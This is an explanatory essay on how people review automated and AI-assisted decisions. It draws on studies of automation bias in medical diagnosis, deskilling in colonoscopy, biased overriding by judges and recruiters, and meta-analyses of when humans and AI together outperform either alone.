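A person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. That delay is acceptable when someone is reviewing a claim, but it is too long when a car is approaching an obstacle.

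### Seeing the machine's answer first

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer before the evidence may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. A possible remedy is to have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

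The participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Its real accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

Participants who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer did worse in the final block, where the AI was always wrong. They got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had remained about as accurate as before, so they were giving up correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers. The researchers suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence fell faster than their trust in it. Only six of the 48 mentioned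 without prompting that the AI had got worse.

In the first block, review made a good system worse. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81%, so the error rate nearly doubled. By the formula above, they must have overturned a right answer in at least 9% of cases, however many wrong answers they caught. When the AI deteriorated, participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

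The experiment was artificial, since the participants had no patient to examine and few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and this mismatch may explain part of the poor result. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an independent first answer will protect a reviewer's judgment.

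### Bainbridge's ironies

Reviewers also struggle when errors are rare, because they get little practice and have little to keep them alert. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators who monitor automatic control systems, mainly in industrial plants, and take over when the systems fail.

Bainbridge begins with designers who want to remove the operator because they consider people unreliable. Designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Most of the ironies Bainbridge describes concern the two jobs designers leave to the operator, taking over and monitoring.

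Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of watching the machine, the experienced operator may control the process no better than a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

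Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds must act on very little information.

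Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

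Bainbridge argues that a human monitor can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules if it decides faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria. The monitor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the monitor's judgment should prevail when the monitor and the computer disagree.

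The remedies also have drawbacks. Managers could keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, but operators would then stop trusting it. Making the computer work slowly enough, and by simple enough methods, for a person to follow might make it less efficient. Operators can practise on simulators, but only for faults that someone has thought of. Ironically, the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

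The paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, and some of it applies poorly to paperwork. Handling a stream of different files is more engaging than watching a steady dial, and a caseworker can usually take an hour over a difficult one. The task the paper calls "impossible" is also easier when the person knows something the computer doesn't. But the arguments about skill and knowledge apply to anyone who moves from making decisions to checking them.

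Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find the same irony in some AI-based medical diagnosis, where doctors oversee systems meant to outperform them. They also cite cases where operators caught a machine's errors, so people can sometimes oversee such systems effectively despite this difficulty.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

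The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancerous). AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients'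 age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study could not establish that this was a rapid loss of skill, although it looks like one. The researchers did not randomise doctors to use the tool or do without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working in more of a hurry, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

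In the later period, doctors using the AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived. This is another reason to be cautious about blaming lost skill. If lost skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for at least some of it, and perhaps it did. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

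*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. Their rate after it was removed was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

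The Norwegian study had more examinations per doctor, but some of the less experienced doctors did few in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest change. It also relied on doctors' own estimates of polyp size. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

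Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. In that case, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without forgetting how to find adenomas. This would be reassuring for a hospital that withdraws its AI, but less so for a benefits office whose caseworkers keep using the software every day.

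## What happens when people review automated decisions

Researchers have found that some reviewers catch the software's mistakes, some rubber-stamp its decisions, and some engage in **biased overriding**, which means changing outputs because of who the person is, whether or not the output is wrong. Either failure could leave the fictional benefits office with 500 wrong decisions. One team of caseworkers might approve everything. Another might open the files and overturn hundreds of decisions, but overturn as many right ones as wrong ones because it gives the benefit of the doubt mainly to claimants who resemble the caseworkers. A manager who only counted overrides would think the second team was doing well.

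### Rejecting advice without telling good from bad

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals protect applicants from discriminatory software. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had in mind scandals including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system helped decide whom to target for suspension and investigation.

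The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job, and to simulate a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

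Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The fair software's grades were shown to 474 of them and the generic software's to 477, while 460 decided alone. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent it. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair software favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic software favoured men. The fair software did not reduce bias based on nationality.

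Participants were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic one, and they often rejected both. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Rejections protect applicants only if reviewers reject discriminatory advice more often than fair advice. In the notation used earlier, h has to be higher than f, and here they were about equal. If reviewers follow 55 of every 100 recommendations from each system, they accept 55 from the discriminatory system and reject 45 from the fair one. Accepting 55% of recommendations at random would work just as well.

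This comparison is between whole systems, and the two systems probably recommended the same applicant in many pairs. Equal averages could therefore hide a few cases where reviewers were right to reject a recommendation. If so, there were too few of these cases to stop the generic software from shifting choices against women.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever software they had, instead of rejecting some of its recommendations. Those with software earned no more than those without. The software shifted the average choice but did not reduce individual bias. Participants had stated in advance which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices just as much with software as without it.

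In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. The experiment is good evidence that individual oversight failed, but it did not test an integrated system.

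Software that ignores race can still produce racially uneven results when people adjust its predictions. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a statistical model's prediction. The profiles included the defendant's race, but the model did not use it.

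A prediction earned 1 point if it was certain and right, 0 if it was certain and wrong, and 0.75 if it was 50%. A false positive was a predicted violation that never happened, with 50% as the cut-off for predicting one.

| | People alone | People shown the model's prediction | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False-positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

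Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but they lost part of the benefit when they adjusted the prediction, and only 24% of people beat the model. The model wasn't especially good. About 30% of released defendants in the wider dataset broke the terms of their release. If the same was true of this sample, someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.79.

Participants had little idea when to override the model. Those who were more confident did worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

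Participants' adjustments also differed by race. They went above the model's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants. They went below it 29% of the time for Black defendants and 37% of the time for white defendants. Green and Chen found no direct effect of race on these adjustments once they accounted for defendants' other characteristics. Participants were reacting to factors such as prior arrests and convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The model had already counted these factors, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

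The participants were members of the public who read short profiles and never met a defendant. A judge may have useful information that the model lacks, so the experiment can't show how judges would behave.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Experts can also make mistakes by following software too closely. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

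| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

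In a newer University of Nottingham study, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the tool. Yet the readers didn't simply obey it. They correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, up from 21% unaided.

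Eye-tracking suggests that the readers kept looking. When the tool had missed a cancer, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds without the tool. This doesn't look like rubber-stamping, although an inspector who saw only the results might think it was. The study was small, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a reader would expect in routine screening.

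False alarms from AI can sway less experienced readers of medical scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

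Language models may make the problem worse, because fluent, assured text can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but notes that the clinical studies it identified did not test it directly.

### Judges who overrule the score

Judges often ignore software recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in courts and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In 2011, for example, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores before trial. According to an analysis described by Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

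Two analyses of how Kentucky judges used a risk assessment tool disagree about its effect on racial disparities. The one that Green and Chen describe found no effect. The other, by Alex Albright, found that the gap widened, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Judges in whiter counties complied with the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

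A judge who agrees with the software may have reached the same view independently, so the rate of agreement doesn't show how much the software influenced the judge. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a tool that recommends whether to release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data from the same trial, found that providing the tool's scores had little overall effect on decisions, so much of the agreement in the remaining cases was probably coincidence.

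Judges may also have aims that the software wasn't designed to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The scores had some influence, as offenders just below the cut-off for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it. But fewer than half of those recommended for diversion received it, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

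One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable, so these overrides were not necessarily mistakes. The racial pattern is harder to defend. In the courts where the tool had most influence, judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

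Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid some of this difficulty by studying bail, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. They used records from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

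If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Using the same release rate keeps a lenient judge from looking inaccurate just for being lenient. The researchers had to estimate some outcomes statistically, since nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

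On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

All these judges had the same authority and could improve on the algorithm's decisions by considering facts it left out, but most made the decisions worse. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

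### Rejections at a glance

The clearest evidence of rubber-stamping comes from the ICO's talks with employers about recruitment software, which ran from March 2025 to January 2026 and led to its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Most of the employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at candidates' scores and selected people for the next stage. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO concludes that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

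In the ICO's case study, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person makes the final click.

Under this arrangement, the manager may notice when the software rates a weak candidate too highly, but will almost never notice when it rates a strong candidate too low, so the candidates who most need a second opinion don't get one.

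More training might not change this, since the manager already knows the rule. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company receiving around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. As in the benefits office, reviewing them all properly would take one person about a year. Employers buy the software largely to avoid that work, and the ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and meaningful review was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

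The ICO spoke to employers who volunteered and did not audit them. It found that review was often nominal, but it did not examine outcomes, so its findings do not show how many good candidates were rejected.

### When reviewers improve on the software

At another recruitment business, human review made the results more equal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review that list before searching for more candidates themselves, or skip it and search from the start.

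Kaya and Bogers compared how likely women and men were to be selected, expressed as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means both were equally likely to be selected, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected than men.

| How the candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Taken from the top of the software's list without review | 0.70 |
| Chosen by recruiters from the software's list | 0.79 |
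| Found by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Found by recruiters after reviewing the list | 0.88 |

For vacancies where recruiters reviewed the list, the overall ratio was 0.85, better than either the software or the recruiters achieved alone. The ratio was also higher among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they only viewed.

Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies could explain some of the improvement. The measure covers only gender balance, not whether the candidates suited the job or were hired.

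Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues showed gender and nationality to the professionals in their experiment. This could help explain why the Danish recruiters reduced the software's bias and the professionals did not. No one has tested that explanation, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

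A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the software sometimes showed the wrong score. Most errors were small, but some were large. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, but because of the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores later and see what workers did when the software had shown them a wrong one.

The workers had not been ignoring the software. Among cases whose recalculated score made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly:

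- **Scores that were too high.** Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label.
- **Scores that were too low.** Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest.

The later investigations suggest that many of these overrides were sensible. Among investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted the family for services in more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

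Workers therefore overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They could somewhat tell good advice from bad, unlike the professionals who rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. Below the highest scores, they also did little to correct scores that were too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. Workers heard the call and had both the access and the time to check the county's records, which still contained correct information where the software had read zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. The software didn't explain its score, which may have helped by giving workers a reason to check the records themselves.

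The workers could disagree with most scores without a supervisor's approval, and they closed about a third of the cases where they needed it. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so nobody knows which of them mattered. They also wonder whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well, as Bainbridge did about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

The bail judges also had authority and extra information, but most of their overrides did harm. The tasks may explain the difference, because a call worker could find a missing record by opening a file, while a judge had to predict how a defendant would behave after release. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the workers mainly against the score the software should have shown, which is an easier standard than outperforming software that works properly. The recalculated scores may also reflect changes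 made to the records after the call, although the researchers think this had less effect than the software fault.

Reviewers can sometimes reduce bias in child welfare as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the software did not significantly change racial disparities, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Pennsylvania study in which call screeners reduced the disparity between Black and white children that an algorithm would have produced.

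### Telling rubber-stamping from biased overriding

Counting overrides tells an office little about their quality. Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 2,000 refusals are wrong, and its caseworkers overturn 100 refusals. If they overturn the 100 wrong ones, the review is perfect. If they choose at random, they correct only about five. If they choose claimants who resemble themselves, they might also correct about five, and they treat everyone else unfairly. To distinguish these cases, the office has to know which refusals were wrong and whether similar claimants had the same chance of an override.

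By that standard, the failures look like this:

| Reviewers | What they did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| British hiring managers | Rejected low-scoring candidates after a glance | Rubber-stamping |
| Radiologists | Examined the images but often followed wrong suggestions | Over-reliance, without rubber-stamping |
| Hiring and lending professionals | Rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, and kept their own preferences | Indiscriminate and biased overriding |
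| Members of the public predicting risk | Raised predictions more often for Black defendants | Biased overriding |
| Virginia judges | Spared young defendants and, in some courts, high-scoring white ones | Selective overriding, defensible for age but not for race |
| Most of the bail judges | Overrode often, with worse results than the algorithm | Inaccurate overriding |

The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make another worse. Encouraging hiring managers to overrule the software might help some good candidates in the red pile, but encouraging judges to do the same would give a biased judge more opportunities to act on that bias. Requiring a supervisor to approve each override might restrain that judge, but it would give a busy hiring manager another reason to accept the score.

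## When people and AI together do better than either alone

Green and Chen's volunteers predicted defendants' behaviour better with a statistical model than without one, but the model alone did better still. Researchers use the term **augmentation** for cases like this, where a person with AI does better than the person alone. The volunteers did not achieve **synergy**, which requires the person with AI to do better than the AI alone as well.

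If the law requires a caseworker to decide every claim, the fictional benefits office only needs to know whether the software helps the caseworker, which is called augmentation. If the office may let the software decide, accuracy justifies adding a reviewer only if the reviewer and software together are more accurate than the software alone, which requires synergy.

### Comparing experiments on one scale

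One experiment may count correct diagnoses, while another may measure how many minutes a task takes. To combine such results, researchers convert each one into an effect size, such as **Hedges' g**. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences.

Suppose the benefits office tests two groups of 20 caseworkers on claims with known answers. Those working alone get 90% right on average, and those who see the software's output get 92%. The standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The software alone gets 95% right. Before the correction, the effect sizes are:

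- augmentation: (92 − 90) ÷ 5 = 0.40
- synergy: (92 − 95) ÷ 5 = −0.60

The second calculation uses 95 because the software alone does better than people alone. For groups of this size, the correction multiplies each figure by about 0.98, which gives a g of 0.39 for augmentation and −0.59 for synergy. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The value of g depends on how much results vary, so it does not measure how many errors are at stake. If the caseworkers' results had varied twice as much, the same two-point improvement would have produced half the effect size.

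### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included a paper only if it measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. The database search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 met the criteria. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several kinds of AI help or measured several outcomes.

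Vaccaro and colleagues combined the 370 results using a three-level model, which separates chance variation in each result, differences between results within one experiment, and differences between experiments. A simple average would treat all the results as independent, so an experiment that tested ten versions of a screen would count ten times.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
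|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy, people better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Synergy, AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
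| Synergy, no explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| Synergy, AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| Synergy, no confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely, and among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. The average benefit to people may be somewhat overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour experiments in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for experiments in which the combination beat both.

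In a decision task, the participant chooses from a set of options or gives a number, as when a caseworker approves or denies a claim. In a creation task, the participant makes something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the gain for creation tasks could be due to chance.

Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average. An explanation on the caseworker's screen might therefore help the office meet the AI Act's requirement that reviewers can interpret the output, without making decisions more accurate.

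### Why the result depends on who is better alone

People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall may also be better at deciding when to trust it.

A simpler explanation is that synergy is measured against whichever partner does better alone. When people are better, synergy and augmentation both compare the combination with people alone, but when the AI is better, synergy requires beating the AI. In the meta-analysis, AI helped people more when it was the stronger partner (0.74) than when it was the weaker one (0.40), but even with the larger improvement, people using AI did worse than the AI alone.

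In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on how people respond to AI advice in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the caseworkers respond to advice at these rates, however good the software is, and that their errors are unrelated to the software's. If caseworkers are right 90% of the time and the software 95%, both are right on 85.5% of claims. Only the caseworker is right on 4.5%, and keeping the right answer in 80% of those adds 3.6 points. Only the software is right on 9.5%, and switching in 34% of those adds 3.2 points. The total is about 92.3%. The same calculation for better and worse software gives:

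| Software alone | Caseworker alone | Caseworker with software | Change from caseworker alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 90% | 90.8% | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
| 95% | 90% | 92.3% | +2.3 points | −2.7 points |
| 99% | 90% | 93.2% | +3.2 points | −5.8 points |

The last column changes sign even though the caseworkers judge advice equally well in every row. The reversal in the meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that stronger performers judge advice better. They may still do so, since the gain in the first row is small.

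### Fake hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their explanation with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They argue that people who could barely spot fake reviews also couldn't tell when to trust the AI, while people who were good at identifying birds could. The details of the experiment only partly support this.

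Cabrera and colleagues used a simulated AI so they could control where it failed. Online workers each judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. The researchers told them that the AI was 90% accurate. Some participants also saw a warning beside each item from a weak group, stating how often the AI failed on items of that kind.

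The published confidence intervals imply that the 69% and 90% in the table come from the participants who saw these warnings. Without the warnings, the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task.

In the bird task, one group that the AI was weak on consisted of two similar woodpeckers. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse on these birds than participants who had no AI. So people who were better than the AI overall followed it where it was weak, and used their own knowledge only when warned.

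In the hotel task, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the weak groups. Participants could have done better without being able to recognise fake reviews. Each review was either real or fake, and the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so the opposite answer would have been right on 80% of them. A participant who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on both weak groups would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, and easily beaten the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know what to do with the warning.

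In a third task, which Vaccaro and colleagues do not discuss, participants classified satellite images. People alone got about 90% right and the AI got 73%, but the AI did not significantly improve people's accuracy, with or without warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think there was little room for improvement, and that participants were good enough to correct the AI's errors unprompted. This fits the idea that skilled people know when to distrust an AI, but being better than the AI does not guarantee synergy.

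Each version of each task had only about 25 participants, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. But it suggests that people need both a sign that the AI is likely to be wrong and a way to reach the right answer. A caseworker who outperforms the software on average may still have no sign of when it is likely to be wrong.

### One arrangement, tested many times

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final choice. The component-level conception relies on this checkpoint. The negative average therefore means that people with the final say usually fail to improve on an AI that is better than they are. It is little evidence about a redesigned system in which people and software do different parts of the work.

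Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work into subtasks in advance, as Vaccaro and colleagues describe:

- **Assessing patients.** Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback.
- **Classifying images.** The AI kept the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the others, a form of deferral. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
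- **Summarising posts.** The AI wrote a draft and a person edited it. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved without a draft.

The pooled synergy for these experiments was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. So the meta-analysis provides fairly strong evidence that a checkpoint tends to lower accuracy when the AI is better alone, but very little evidence that dividing the work would do better.

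### Participants who never learned the answer

The experiments may also underestimate what a checkpoint can achieve, because most participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed all 74 papers. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback on outcomes.

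Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without this feedback:

| Experiments | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The model estimates each column separately, so the differences do not exactly match the other figures.

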